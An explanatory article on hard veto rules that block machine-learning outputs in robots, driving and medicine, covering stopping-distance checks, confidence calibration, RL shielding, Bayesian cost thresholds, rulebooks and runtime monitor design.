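# Hard veto rules over machine-learning outputs: when physical or ontological evidence should override model confidence

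## What is a hard veto, and how does it differ from a confidence threshold?

A hard veto is a fixed rule that blocks an action proposed by a machine-learning system whenever a stated condition holds, however confident the system is. Such rules matter most where one wrong output can injure someone, as in driving, aviation, robotics and medicine. The condition may be physical, such as a vehicle having less room ahead than it needs to stop. It may also be ontological, meaning that it depends on what kind of thing something is. For example, a veto can block a recommendation of amoxicillin for a patient with a penicillin allergy, because amoxicillin is a penicillin.

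A warehouse robot shows how the physical kind works. Or (2026), in *Silent Failures in Physical AI*, describes a mobile robot with the instruction to move to a pallet. Its planner, a learned model, proposes a velocity command down an aisle. Before the command reaches the motors, a separate check computes how much room the robot needs to stop:

$$d_{\text{stop}} = v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2a} + d_{\text{margin}}$$

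Here $v$ is the speed, $\tau$ the delay between sensing and braking, $a$ the deceleration the brakes can deliver, and $d_{\text{margin}}$ a safety margin. At 1.2 m/s, with a delay of 0.25 s, the robot covers 0.30 m before the brakes act. Braking at 1.6 m/s² takes another 0.45 m. A margin of 0.20 m brings the total to 0.95 m.

The check compares that figure with the reliable clearance, which is the estimated distance to the nearest obstacle minus the uncertainty in the estimate. Something hides part of the aisle from the robot, and the reliable clearance drops to 0.8 m. That is less than 0.95 m, so the check blocks the move.

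The planner's confidence in its proposal doesn't affect the result, because the comparison has no term for confidence. The robot needs the same 0.95 m whether the planner's score is 99% or 60%. Lowering the speed to about 1.04 m/s would reduce the required distance to 0.8 m, and the move would pass.

The main finding of Barak Or's review is that existing research is missing a check of this kind. The finding warrants some caution because Or is the founder and chief executive of STATE16, a company in this market. The arithmetic is ordinary mechanics, and industry already uses the same reasoning. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, describes speed and separation monitoring, in which a robot keeps a protective distance that allows for motion, reaction time, stopping time and uncertainty.

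### The terms

The planner is a *learned component*, meaning its behaviour comes from training on data. Testers can check an ordinary component against a written specification. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) explains that for a learned component, the specification is the set of training examples. Nobody can collect an example of every possible input, so this specification is always incomplete. One system for telling bears from dogs turned out to identify bears by the snow in the background.

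*Model confidence* is the score a learned component attaches to its own output. *CalVLA* (Godwin, 2026) examined this score in OpenVLA, a model that turns a camera image and a written instruction into robot movements. For each step, the model outputs seven values, one per dimension of movement, and assigns a probability to every option it could have picked. A high probability on the picked options means that the model strongly prefers this movement to others, but it doesn't establish how likely the task is to succeed. Godwin tested whether lower confidence predicted failure in 100 simulated test cases. The unmodified model scored 0.4485, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Extra training on past successes and failures raised the score to about 0.74, while task success fell from 58% to 55%. These results cover one model on one simulated benchmark, and other models may do better,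 but a designer can't assume that a robot's confidence predicts failure until someone has measured it.

The stopping-distance test is a *deterministic check*, a computation that always gives the same answer for the same input. It uses *physical evidence*, meaning a measurement, or a quantity computed from measurements using known physics, that is relevant to whether an action is safe.

The allergy rule relies on *ontological evidence*. In computing, an ontology is a formal statement of what kinds of things exist in a domain, how they relate, and what cannot be true together. The evidence is a contradiction between an output and the ontology. *Physical AI* gives the example of a household robot that mixes incompatible cleaning agents. The robot may carry out each movement perfectly, and a force sensor would detect nothing wrong, because the hazard comes from what the two liquids are.

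A *runtime monitor* is a component that checks a running system against a stated condition. Some monitors only raise an alarm. A monitor enforces a hard veto when it can also stop the action. The *fallback* is whatever the system does next.

A veto can err by blocking a safe action (a *false halt*) or by letting a dangerous one through (a *missed hazard*). The warehouse case may well be a false halt. Without the 0.20 m margin, the robot needs only 0.75 m to stop, so with 0.8 m of clearance it would have stopped 5 cm short of the obstacle, provided the figures for delay and braking were accurate. The margin allows for errors in those figures, but it also causes some unnecessary stops.

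### Thresholds, penalties and stop buttons

A confidence threshold also blocks actions, which is why people confuse it with a veto. Gaus, Ilg and Haeufle (2026), in *When to Act*, designed one for a device that steadies the movements of people with tremor or ataxia. A neural network takes in gaze, hand and scene data and predicts what the user is about to do, such as reach or pour. The device assists only if the network's confidence $\hat{c}$ reaches a set level $\tau$ (a different $\tau$ from the delay above):

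$$\text{ACT} \iff \hat{c} \geq \tau$$

Otherwise it follows the user's movement passively. The team first calibrates the confidence, adjusting it so that, for example, about 90% of the predictions given 90% confidence are right.

This rule is just as fixed and deterministic as the stopping-distance test, but its evidence comes from a different source. The score $\hat{c}$ comes from the same network that made the prediction, so an error that raises the network's confidence also helps the action pass the threshold. Gaus and colleagues show that if the calibration error is at most $\varepsilon$, at least a share $\tau - \varepsilon$ of the assisted actions will be correct, but this guarantee describes an average over many actions. A perfectly calibrated planner with a threshold of 0.99 may still be wrong once in a hundred moves. Its score doesn't identify which move is wrong, whereas a measurement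 of the aisle provides evidence about the specific move being considered.

A veto also allows some moves that a confidence threshold would block. If the aisle is clear for ten metres, for example, the veto allows a move even if the planner scored it at 30%. A designer may want both rules. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a sample control loop with a separate branch for each. The program substitutes a safe action if the proposal commits a hard violation, and sends the proposal to a person for approval if it is only uncertain.

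A penalty in training works much earlier. In reinforcement learning, a program (the "agent") learns by trial and error from rewards, and a designer can subtract reward for dangerous behaviour. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) compared this with blocking in a small grid world where slippery tiles lie near lava. Every agent received +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for slipping into the lava. With the penalty alone, the agent learned to earn a reasonable reward but kept ending up in the lava throughout training. Other agents trained behind a shield, which computes the risk of every action in every state beforehand and removes actions whose risk exceeds a limit, here 1% or 0.1%. These agents had only a few accidents, which remained possible because the limits were above zero and the slipping was random. The results are averages over five runs in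 a toy world, and the shield had an exact model of that world, which is not available for a real warehouse.

A penalty can fail to prevent a dangerous action because it leaves the action available and only lowers its value. If an agent values a forbidden shortcut at 50 and the best permitted route at 30, a penalty of 10 leaves the shortcut ahead, but a penalty of 25 does not. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) treats the general case for a single decision. A large enough penalty ensures a permitted choice if the values have a known bound, but no fixed penalty does if they can vary without bound.

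More elaborate training methods limit the expected total of safety costs, but *Physical AI* notes that meeting this limit on average guarantees nothing about an individual run. *ShieldVLA* (2026) makes the same objection to SafeVLA, a safety-training method for robot models. Penalties are still useful because a model that proposes fewer dangerous actions triggers the veto less often.

An emergency stop differs from a hard veto in that a person has to trigger it. ISO (2006), the international standards body, defined it as a function meant to avert or reduce hazards and to "be initiated by a single human action". ANSI, its American counterpart, lists a palm button, a rope and a foot pedal among the forms it can take. A hard veto doesn't depend on anyone noticing the hazard. If a person takes one second to hit the button, a robot moving at 1.2 m/s travels 1.2 m in that time, far enough to hit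 an obstacle 0.8 m away. But a person can also press the button for a reason that no rule-writer foresaw. The later edition of the standard, ISO (2015), treats the emergency stop as a complement to other protective measures, and it makes sense to use it the same way alongside a veto.

### Blocking one action and commanding another

A hard veto rules out an output but doesn't specify what the system should do instead. A car at motorway speed that is barred from continuing in its lane still has to do something in the next second, and an aircraft cannot simply stop. Every veto therefore needs a fallback, such as braking, holding position or handing over to a person.

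Pranger and Könighofer's software keeps the two jobs apart. One version of their shield lets the agent choose an action $a$ in a state $s$ and then applies this rule:

$$\text{executed action} = \begin{cases} a & \text{if its risk is within the limit} \\ f(s,a) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The shield calculates the risk, but the designer has to supply the fallback $f$, which might be a braking command or the safest action available. A second version of the shield filters the actions before the agent chooses. In states where no action meets the limit, it allows the least dangerous ones, so the agent takes an action that breaks the limit.

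States in which none of a model's proposals is safe can be common. In *Detecting Is Not Choosing*, Bolla (2026) tested a filter for robot-arm models in simulation. At each decision, the filter previewed the model's first choice in an exact copy of the simulator and, if it was unsafe, looked for a better one among the model's other proposals. On one benchmark, none of 64 proposals was safe at 43% of the decisions where the first choice was unsafe; on another, it was 44%. Drawing more samples from the same model would have been a poor way to find a safe action in those cases. Bolla's filter could also fall back on two hand-written motions, lifting the arm and lifting it away from the nearest object. Without them, the share of safe episodes was 5.8 percentage points lower on the first benchmark and 9.5 points lower on the second.

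Bolla also trained models to do the filter's job without the simulator. They were good at recognising dangerous situations, but when ranking the possible actions within one situation they scored 0.55 to 0.56, where 0.5 is chance. A model that detects danger reliably may therefore be nearly useless for choosing which action to take.

The fallback also determines when the veto has to act. *Physical AI* describes a robot that is still inside its permitted area but moving too fast to stop before the edge. A rule that checks only position would block too late. The warehouse formula avoids this because it includes the distance needed for braking, which is the fallback. If a wet floor reduces deceleration to 0.8 m/s², the braking distance doubles to 0.90 m and the robot needs 1.40 m of clearance.

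### Origins

Hard vetoes are much older than machine learning. Mechanical interlocks make a dangerous combination of actions physically impossible. Nineteenth-century railway engineers, for example, linked the levers in signal boxes so that a signalman could not clear two conflicting routes at once. Electrical and then programmable systems later did the same job in industry. The National Academies list emergency shutdown systems in nuclear plants, automatic train protection and safety lockouts in factories among today's safety-critical systems. IEC 61508, a general standard, sets requirements for electronic and programmable safety systems, and cars and railways have their own standards. In all of these cases, the protected machinery had a written specification.

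Researchers responded to learned controllers by placing monitors around them. In 2015, Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues published a method for generating shields automatically, and in 2018 Alshiekh and colleagues brought shields to reinforcement learning. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) describes several related designs, including some that switch to a backup controller when they cannot certify that the robot could recover from the learned action (the older Simplex architecture also switches controllers). These designs protect the system while it runs, without constraining how the model is trained.

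### Deterministic does not mean correct

A deterministic check gives the same answer every time for the same inputs, even when that answer is wrong. In the warehouse example, Or describes how this could happen when the robot's map is out of date and shows free space where a pallet now stands. The planner proposes a shortcut through that space. If the stopping-distance test takes its clearance from the same map, it might compare 0.95 m with a mapped clearance of 3 m and let the robot proceed. The formula and arithmetic are correct, but the robot still hits the pallet. To prevent this, Or proposes another check on whether the information about the surroundings is fresh and reliable enough to act on.

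Rules in formal logic have the same weakness. A program can prove that a plan never brings bleach and acid together, but carrying out the plan could still mix them if the camera system has mislabelled a bottle. According to *Physical AI*, safety claims should account for such recognition errors.

The problem is most serious when the veto's own condition comes from a learned model. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared a hard cut-off, which excludes every action a learned safety estimate marks as unsafe, with a soft version that only makes those actions less likely. The two performed similarly on both reward and safety in most test environments. The National Academies raise a related concern that a machine-learning detector meant to switch off a vehicle's automation in fog or rain will itself make mistakes. The stopping-distance veto is more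 reliable, but it guarantees that the robot stops in time only if the obstacle is at least as far away as the sensors indicate and the brakes deliver their 1.6 m/s².

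## When should evidence overrule a confident model?

A veto's sensor will sometimes detect an obstacle that isn't there, so the model will sometimes be right when the two conflict. Whether the sensor should override the model depends on how often each is wrong and how much harm each kind of error does. Probability theory can turn those quantities into a rule for when to halt, but the rule requires the model's actual error rate, and the model's confidence is often a poor estimate of it.

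### What a confidence score leaves out

A confidence score is useful to the extent that it is calibrated, meaning that it matches the model's accuracy. Guo, Pleiss, Sun and Weinberger made miscalibration widely known with *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), which found that the deep image classifiers of the time tended to be more confident than accurate. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) also found miscalibration in models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements.

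Language models vary a great deal in how reliable their stated confidence is. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions and had them give a probability for every answer. It used the Brier score, the average of $(p-y)^2$, where $p$ is the stated probability and $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and random guessing among four options at a stated 25% scores 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best with 0.103, about level with a human volunteer who had internet access and one minute per question (0.105). Five of the 15 models did worse than random guessing. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite came last with 0.367, although it was newer than several models that beat it.

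The best-calibrated models tended to be underconfident, so overconfidence isn't universal. Newer flagship models have come out since, but a designer can't infer a model's calibration from its accuracy or release date.

Small models seem to be worse calibrated. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, a 2026 paper on a small Gemma model, cites measurements by Cacioli in which instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters stated near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they were right or wrong. A model may still contain the information needed for a better score. According to *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026), language models carry a well-calibrated internal signal of their accuracy, but the confidence they state is almost unrelated to it.

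Some robot models have no confidence score to calibrate. *VLAConf* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) notes that many current models use flow matching, which generates a continuous movement without assigning probabilities to separate options. The team therefore had to build a score from the model's internal representations and then fit it to labelled successes and failures.

Calibration also depends on the data, so a score that is accurate on ordinary streets may be badly off in conditions the training data didn't cover. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2019) explained one reason in *Why ReLU Networks Yield High-Confidence Predictions Far Away from the Training Data*. ReLU networks, a very common type, compute a function made of flat pieces. Far enough from the training data in almost any direction, the input stays on a single piece, and the gap between the top class's score and the others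 grows linearly with distance. The network's last step converts that gap into a probability, which approaches 100% even though the input is unlike anything in the training data.

*SUPER-AD* (2025) describes a driving planner that veered off the correct path towards areas where a car can't drive, because its map of the scene marked them as drivable with high confidence.

An attacker can deliberately make a network confident in a wrong answer. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) summarizes earlier research on adversarial attacks, in which imperceptible changes to an image make a network give a wrong answer with a very high score. A printed patch or a 3D-printed object placed in the scene can have the same effect. Based on this research, the team's design treats every learned component as untrustworthy.

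### A doubt signal that fired when entropy did not

In *Lucid Dreaming for World Models*, Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for a signal that detects when a situation is unfamiliar to a world model, a network that learns to predict what will follow each action. The usual measure of such a model's uncertainty is entropy, which is low when the prediction puts nearly all its probability on one outcome. Entropy can be low even when the situation is new to the model.

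The team therefore trained the network to keep track of how much experience supports each prediction. They call this total the evidence, $S$, and compute a doubt score from it:

$$u = \frac{W}{W+S}$$

Here $W$ is a constant. If $W$ is 2, 198 units of evidence give a doubt of 1%, and 2 units give 50%. A penalty during training pulls the evidence towards zero, so the evidence should stay high only for combinations of scene and action that the agent has experienced.

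In one test, an agent learned to find its way through a maze. The team then repainted the deep half of a dead end, left every wall in place, and ran the same agent once with a veto and once without. The veto made the agent turn away if its doubt stayed above a threshold for three frames in a row. With the veto, which fired at step 24, the agent reached its goal at step 190. Without it, the agent circled the room until step 262 and reached the goal at step 362. In that run, the agent's entropy exceeded its own threshold for only one frame, so a three-frame rule based on entropy would never have fired.

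The team also tried the veto on a map where they had opened a sealed room. It fired 127 times on that map, always inside the newly opened room. On the repainted map it fired 18 times, 16 of them in places the team had changed. Across the two maps, 143 of 145 vetoes were in changed places. These figures don't cover the times when the veto should have fired and didn't. Another test gives some idea of those, because doubt raised an alarm on 25 of 29 walks into the opened room and missed four. The veto experiment's comparison with entropy covers only one walk, but on ten further walks through the opened door, doubt raised an alarm on eight and entropy on none.

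The doubt signal is learned, and it comes from the same part of the network that makes the predictions, so whatever corrupts one may corrupt the other. It also responds to unfamiliarity, not danger. The repainted dead end contained no new hazard. Turning back happened to save time there, but a robot that halted in every repainted corridor would be hard to use.

### The odds and the costs

Suppose a range sensor reports an obstacle in the warehouse robot's path while the model's output is "clear". Let $H$ stand for a real hazard, $E$ for the sensor's report and $M$ for the model's output. Bayes' rule gives the odds of a hazard after both:

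$$\frac{P(H\mid E,M)}{P(\neg H\mid E,M)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\neg H)} \times \frac{P(E\mid H)}{P(E\mid \neg H)} \times \frac{P(M\mid E,H)}{P(M\mid E,\neg H)}$$

The first factor is the prior odds, which are the odds of a hazard before seeing any reading or output. An ontology can also shift these odds. The other two factors are likelihood ratios, each comparing how often a reading or output occurs when the hazard is real with how often it occurs when the path is clear.

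The last ratio covers only cases where the sensor has fired. A model that is very accurate on average may be much less accurate in those cases.

Now let $C_{\text{false}}$ be the cost of a false halt, $C_{\text{miss}}$ the cost of a missed hazard, and $p$ the probability that the hazard is real. Proceeding costs $p\,C_{\text{miss}}$ on average and halting costs $(1-p)\,C_{\text{false}}$. Halting is therefore cheaper when

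$$\frac{p}{1-p} > \frac{C_{\text{false}}}{C_{\text{miss}}}$$

The harm counted on each side has to include any risk the fallback brings. For example, *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, warns that emergency braking can reduce collisions but add to the risk of rear-end crashes if it triggers too often.

Suppose the prior odds of an obstacle are 1 to 10,000, and a sensor detects 99% of obstacles and triggers falsely once in 10,000 checks of a clear path. Its likelihood ratio is 0.99 / 0.0001 = 9,900, so a trigger raises the odds to about 1 to 1. In 100 million checks, the sensor would catch 9,900 of about 10,000 real obstacles and trigger falsely about 10,000 times, so about half the halts would be false even with a sensor this good.

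Next, the model outputs "clear" with 99% confidence, and in cases like this one it's right 99% of the time. That output is about 100 times as common when the path is clear as when it's blocked, so it divides the odds of a blocked path by 100, to 1/100. If a collision is as bad as 1,000 needless stops, the threshold is 1/1,000, and the robot should halt despite the model's output. If a collision is only as bad as 50 needless stops, the threshold is 1/50, and the robot should proceed.

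An absolute veto is right when no model output could bring the odds below the threshold. If the model can divide the odds by at most 100, this holds here for every cost ratio below about 1/100. The designer can then omit the model's output from the check, because it would never change the decision.

The sensor's false-trigger rate matters just as much. With one false trigger in 10 million checks, the odds would be about 990 after the sensor fires and about 10 after the model reports "clear", so the robot should halt even if a needless stop is as bad as a collision. With one false trigger in 100 checks, the odds would be 1/100 after the sensor fires and 1/10,000 after the model reports "clear". The robot should then proceed even if a needless stop is only 1/1,000 as bad as a collision, so a veto based on that sensor shouldn't be absolute.

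### When the model's error rate is wrong

All of this depends on the 99% being correct when the sensor has fired, which happens in about one check in 5,000. A team that measured calibration on 10,000 random checks would see about two such cases, so a good overall result would be almost no evidence that the 99% is correct for them.

In every row of the table, the original sensor has fired and the model's output is "clear". The rows differ in what the team knows about the model.

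| Behaviour of the model when the sensor has fired | Odds of a hazard | Cost ratio 1/1,000 | Cost ratio 1/50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong once in 100 | 1/100 | Halt | Proceed |
| Wrong once in 5, whatever confidence it reports | 1/4 | Halt | Halt |
| Wrong once in 10,000 | 1/10,000 | Proceed | Proceed |
| An attacker can make it output "clear" | about 1 | Halt | Halt |
| Fooled by 9 in 10 of the sensor's false triggers | 1/10 | Halt | Halt |

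The third row shows why it is dangerous to put a model's stated confidence straight into the formula. A stated confidence of 99.99% would switch off the veto at both cost ratios, even if the model were actually wrong one time in five.

In the last row, the sensor and the model share a source of error. Suppose that reflections on a wet floor cause nine in ten of the sensor's false triggers and also make the model output "obstacle". The model would then output "clear" in only about 10% of false triggers instead of 99%. If it still outputs "clear" for 1% of real obstacles, that output is only ten times as common when the path is clear, so it divides the odds of an obstacle by 10. The robot should now halt at 1/50 as well. An output of "obstacle" would multiply the odds by only 1.1 instead of the usual 99 or so, because the model would also output "obstacle" in about 90% of false triggers.

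Misses shared by the sensor and the model are more dangerous, because nothing triggers the veto. When the sensor detects nothing and the model outputs "clear", the odds of a hazard would be about one in 100 million if their errors were independent. If fog hides obstacles from both, so that the model misses nine in ten of the obstacles the sensor misses, the odds are about 90 times higher. Changing the cost ratio doesn't help with this, so the designer needs a sensor that fails for different reasons than the model does.

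### The case for absolute rules

People who favour absolute rules can accept this arithmetic and still deny that anyone knows the numbers well enough to use it. Underestimating the model's error rate can do far more harm than the override was expected to prevent. Suppose the original sensor triggers 100 times, 50 of them for real hazards, and one missed hazard is as bad as 50 needless stops. An absolute veto makes 50 needless stops. If the model can overrule the sensor and is wrong once in 100, the combined harm from missed hazards and needless stops is equivalent to about 25 needless stops. If the model is wrong once in five, it is equivalent to 510.

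A small doubt about the model is therefore enough to cancel the benefit. If a team is 95% sure that the error rate is 1% but thinks there's a 5% chance that it's 20%, letting the model overrule the sensor has an expected cost of 49.7, practically the same as the absolute veto. This calculation makes precise Or's point that a model's likelihood is "not a safety certificate".

Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a separate layer onboard its driverless taxis that checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws, and acts as a "hard backstop" if a path breaks a limit or risks a collision. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), the company's vice president of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, said that purely end-to-end systems, in which one network turns sensor data directly into steering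 commands, could not meet its safety bar. Axios noted that the standards Waymo wants would also favour Waymo because of its head start. The layer isn't fully deterministic, since Waymo calls it "AI-based" and uses reinforcement learning in it. It shows that a leading company thinks a second check is necessary, but it's weaker evidence for fixed rules.

Absolute rules are also easier to audit. After a crash, an investigator can check 0.95 m against 0.8 m and see whether the rule should have fired. The investigator would also need the model's error rate in that situation to judge a weighed decision, and that rate may be in dispute. Mobileye's *Are We on the Edge of a ChatGPT Moment for Autonomous Driving* argues that every decision of a self-driving system should be controllable, and that it's hard to see how regulators could dictate the exact behaviour of an end-to-end network. Mobileye sells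 driving systems, so it too has a stake in the answer.

A middle way is to let rules check parts of a learned system. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025), the company's model outputs explicit objects and road features alongside its internal representations, so other software can validate the model's output while the car is driving.

The last argument for an absolute rule is that a threshold can erode gradually. Suppose a team that should use a cost ratio of 1/1,000 starts letting the model overrule the sensor at odds of 1/100. Each of these decisions costs about ten times as much as halting, on average. Yet 99 in 100 of them end well, and after 50 the team still has a 60% chance of a clean record. Experience will seem to confirm that halting on the sensor's readings is too cautious, and the team may loosen the threshold again. An absolute rule can erode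 too, but someone has to change it explicitly, for instance by trimming its safety margin, and other people can notice and question that change. Only empirical evidence can establish how strong this effect is in real organisations.

### The case for weighing

The formula also provides the best argument against a hard veto. If the likelihood ratios are correct, a decision that uses the model's output is never worse on average than one that ignores it. In the example with 100 triggers, ignoring an accurate model doubled the cost. A noisy rule that always overrides the model also limits the whole system, because improving the model can't prevent any of the rule's false halts.

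An absolute rule also involves weighing. The designer who chose the 0.20 m margin in the stopping-distance check weighed needless stops against collisions once, in advance, without knowing the particular situation in which the rule would fire.

In *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (2026), Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI team, used the example of a puddle to argue for end-to-end driving. A car might have one rule to avoid puddles and another to stay out of the oncoming lane. If a puddle fills the car's own lane, the rules conflict, and the right choice depends on whether another car is coming. Even if the oncoming lane looks empty, something may be blocking the view. Elluswamy concluded that the system has to consider the whole scene, and that splitting the system into modules loses detail about the uncertainty in the raw measurements. Teslarati reported that he calls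 such choices "mini-trolley problems" and thinks that training on human driving teaches a network what people value.

The puddle example is a good argument against writing every driving decision as a separate rule, but a weaker one against a veto, which only has to exclude the worst options. A rule against entering an oncoming lane when a car is too close would still let the network decide about the puddle in all other cases. Another of Elluswamy's examples is a Tesla that began braking before the car ahead had crashed, because that car was turning unusually fast. A stopping-distance check might have reacted later, but it wouldn't have prevented the network from braking early.

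Hand-written rules also become hard to manage in large numbers. In Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, an interview with the head of the British company Wayve, the host recalls that most driving software in 2017 was massive hand-coded programs with cases for things like double-parked cars. Waymo agrees with its rivals about this problem, and moved to fewer, larger models so that data, "rather than brittle human priors", would determine what is relevant. They still disagree mostly about the final check before an action.

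Weighing a sensor's objection against the model's confidence makes sense only if the model stays accurate in the situations where the sensor objects. In *Has Waymo Gone End-to-End AI?*, the researcher Cummings told Yoshida that end-to-end learning works well in near-normal conditions but could fail when conditions no longer match past patterns. If that's right, an absolute veto is better for severe, rare hazards with a precise sensor, while weighing is better for frequent, minor errors on which a team can collect plenty of data.

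### Ranked rules

*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) proposed a middle course for nuTonomy's self-driving cars. Each rule gives a number for how badly an outcome violates it, with zero for full compliance. A speed-limit rule might use the time spent above the limit, and a rule against harming people might use the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies. A rulebook is a set of such rules with an order of priority.

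Under this order, outcome $x$ is at least as good as outcome $y$ if, for every rule that $x$ violates more than $y$ does, there is a higher-priority rule that $x$ violates less. For example, a car that can't stop before an obstacle can either stay in its lane and crash, or cross a double line and avoid the crash. The rule against collisions ranks above the rule about the line, so the car crosses. Saving time or improving comfort could never justify a collision, because the rules for time and comfort rank lower. With a weighted sum, enough comfort can outweigh some amount of danger.

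Unlike a hard veto, a rulebook always selects an action, even when all the options are catastrophic. Censi and colleagues use "no concept of infeasibility", so the car picks the least catastrophic option. A hard veto would block every option and hand over to the fallback.

Strict ranking runs into trouble once outcomes are uncertain. Suppose one manoeuvre has a collision risk of 2 in a million and another 3 in a million, but the first blocks traffic for several minutes. A strict ranking has to choose the first, however small the difference in risk. Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks*, deals with this by giving each rule $i$ a risk measure and an acceptable level $\gamma_i$. If $q_i(\pi)$ is the risk that a plan $\pi$ violates the rule, the comparison uses only the excess:

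$$e_i(\pi) = \max\{q_i(\pi) - \gamma_i,\ 0\}$$

If the acceptable collision risk is 10 in a million, both manoeuvres have an excess of zero, so the lower-ranked rule about traffic decides between them. A third manoeuvre with a risk of 400 in a million would be ruled out. The top rule works like a hard veto as long as at least one option is acceptable. When none is, the system picks the option with the smallest excess.

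Different rules can use different measures of risk. A designer might use the average violation for comfort, but average only the worst few per cent of outcomes for collisions, so that ordinary outcomes don't mask rare disasters. Wongpiromsarn's framework also includes both sides of the dispute as special cases. It reduces to ordinary weighing when all the rules have equal rank, and to a pure ranking when each rule is strictly above the next.

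A rulebook can also handle the puddle by ranking avoiding collisions first, staying out of the oncoming lane second and avoiding puddles third. On an empty road, the car then stays in its lane and drives through the puddle. If the puddle might hide a deep hole, driving through it could exceed the acceptable collision risk, so the car would go around it when it can see far enough ahead to confirm that nothing is coming.

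Someone still has to choose the order of the rules. *ScenicRules* (2026), a driving benchmark, assumes that different situations need different rankings, and includes an algorithm that swaps the priority of groups of rules until the ranking fits human judgements as closely as possible. Without restrictions, this could reintroduce the erosion that absolute rules are meant to prevent. Censi and colleagues suggest a safer approach, in which the car may learn lesser settings from data, such as how much clearance local drivers leave, while the safety rules stay fixed above them. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) describes a system by Manas and Paschke that arranges traffic rules in layers with explicit exceptions. When a car breaks a rule to avoid an accident, the system can log which exception permitted it, so an investigator can check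 the decision afterwards.

A ranking can't correct a bad estimate of risk. If a learned model marks a ditch as drivable with high confidence, as in *SUPER-AD*, the path into it may appear to have an acceptable collision risk, and the top rule will allow that path. For the most severe hazards, a designer can place a hard veto outside the rulebook and base it on a sensor the model doesn't use. The rulebook then chooses only among the actions the veto allows.

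## What physical evidence can overrule a model, and how is it kept apart from learned evidence?

A veto with its own sensor can still depend on a neural network if the network processes the sensor's readings before they reach the rule. A condition stated only in metres and seconds looks physical, but a learned component may have produced those values. To find such dependencies, a designer has to trace each value in the condition back to the physical measurement it came from and note every learned component along the way.

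### From contact switches to anomaly scores

The table orders common kinds of evidence by how much learning lies between the world and the rule, starting with the least.

| Evidence | How it reaches the rule | A typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Contact switch or load cell | An object closes a circuit, or its weight bends a piece of metal | The switch sticks, or the load cell's zero point drifts |
| Raw range reading | A sensor times the echo of a light or sound pulse | The pulse bounces off a snowflake or passes through glass |
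| Quantity computed from readings, such as time to collision | Software applies a known formula to several readings | The software combines readings from two different objects |
| Object reported by a neural detector | A trained network turns an image or scan into a list of objects | The network misses an unusual object |
| Learned anomaly score | A network rates how unlike its training data a scene is | A dangerous scene resembles the training data |

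Time to collision is the distance to an object divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. At 20 m and 5 m/s, it is 4 s. To get the closing speed, the software has to match a reading with an earlier one from the same object. That is easy with a single large object ahead. In a crowd, a designer may use a learned tracker to match the readings, and the time to collision then depends on learning as much as a neural detector's report does, although the formula is the same.

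The table is ordered by how completely an engineer can specify and test the path from a physical event to the rule, not by accuracy. An engineer can press a bumper's contact switch ten thousand times and list the ways it fails, but nobody can list every scene that a neural detector might misread. Still, a good detector can find a pedestrian 50 m away, while the switch closes only when the car touches them.

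Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules for self-driving cars that Mobileye researchers published in 2017, shows how a physical formula can still depend on learned evidence. The rules give each road user duties, such as keeping a safe following distance, and no accident should happen if everyone fulfils them. The following distance depends on speeds, reaction time and braking, like the warehouse robot's stopping distance. But *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) points out that systems applying these rules use the car's full perception software to find other cars and pedestrians. If a neural detector misses a motorcycle, the formula has no distance to test, and the veto fails in the same scene as the planner, even if all its other inputs are measurements.

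### Verifiable, tolerant and sensitive

A designer might respond by giving the monitor its own, simpler perception. Jackson's team, mostly from MIT and the Toyota Research Institute, initially liked this idea but concluded that it wouldn't work for cars. They wanted a monitor to have three properties:

- It should be *verifiable*, meaning small and simple enough for a mathematical proof or exhaustive testing.
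- It should be *tolerant*, meaning that it intervenes only when the proposed action is a real risk, so it causes few false halts.
- It should be *sensitive*, meaning that it keeps the car safe across a wide range of normal conditions, so it misses few hazards. Softening a collision that it could have prevented doesn't count.

Any one of these properties is easy to achieve alone. A monitor can be perfectly sensitive by never letting the car move, or perfectly tolerant by never intervening. The team argued that a conventional monitor can't have all three, and used snow as an example. Suppose the monitor uses LiDAR, which measures distances with laser pulses, and some pulses bounce off snowflakes close to the car. If the monitor treats these reflections as obstacles, the car brakes on an empty road, so the monitor isn't tolerant. If a crude filter discards real obstacles along with the snow,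 the monitor isn't sensitive. An algorithm good enough to tell snow from obstacles makes the monitor much harder to verify.

Automatic emergency braking uses radar to detect that the car in front is too close. The system is fairly simple, but it may brake too late to prevent a crash. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety can be tolerant and sensitive, but only because it relies on perception software that nobody can verify.

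The argument comes from engineering experience and isn't a theorem. The snow filter the team eventually used contains no machine learning, and most of its roughly 2,000 lines come from general-purpose libraries. Verifying that much code takes a lot of work but is possible. The team cites seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 10,000 lines, whose proof took 25 to 30 person-years. Deciding what to prove is harder, because there is no exact definition of how a snowflake looks to a LiDAR. Both problems get much worse with camera images, which usually require neural networks.

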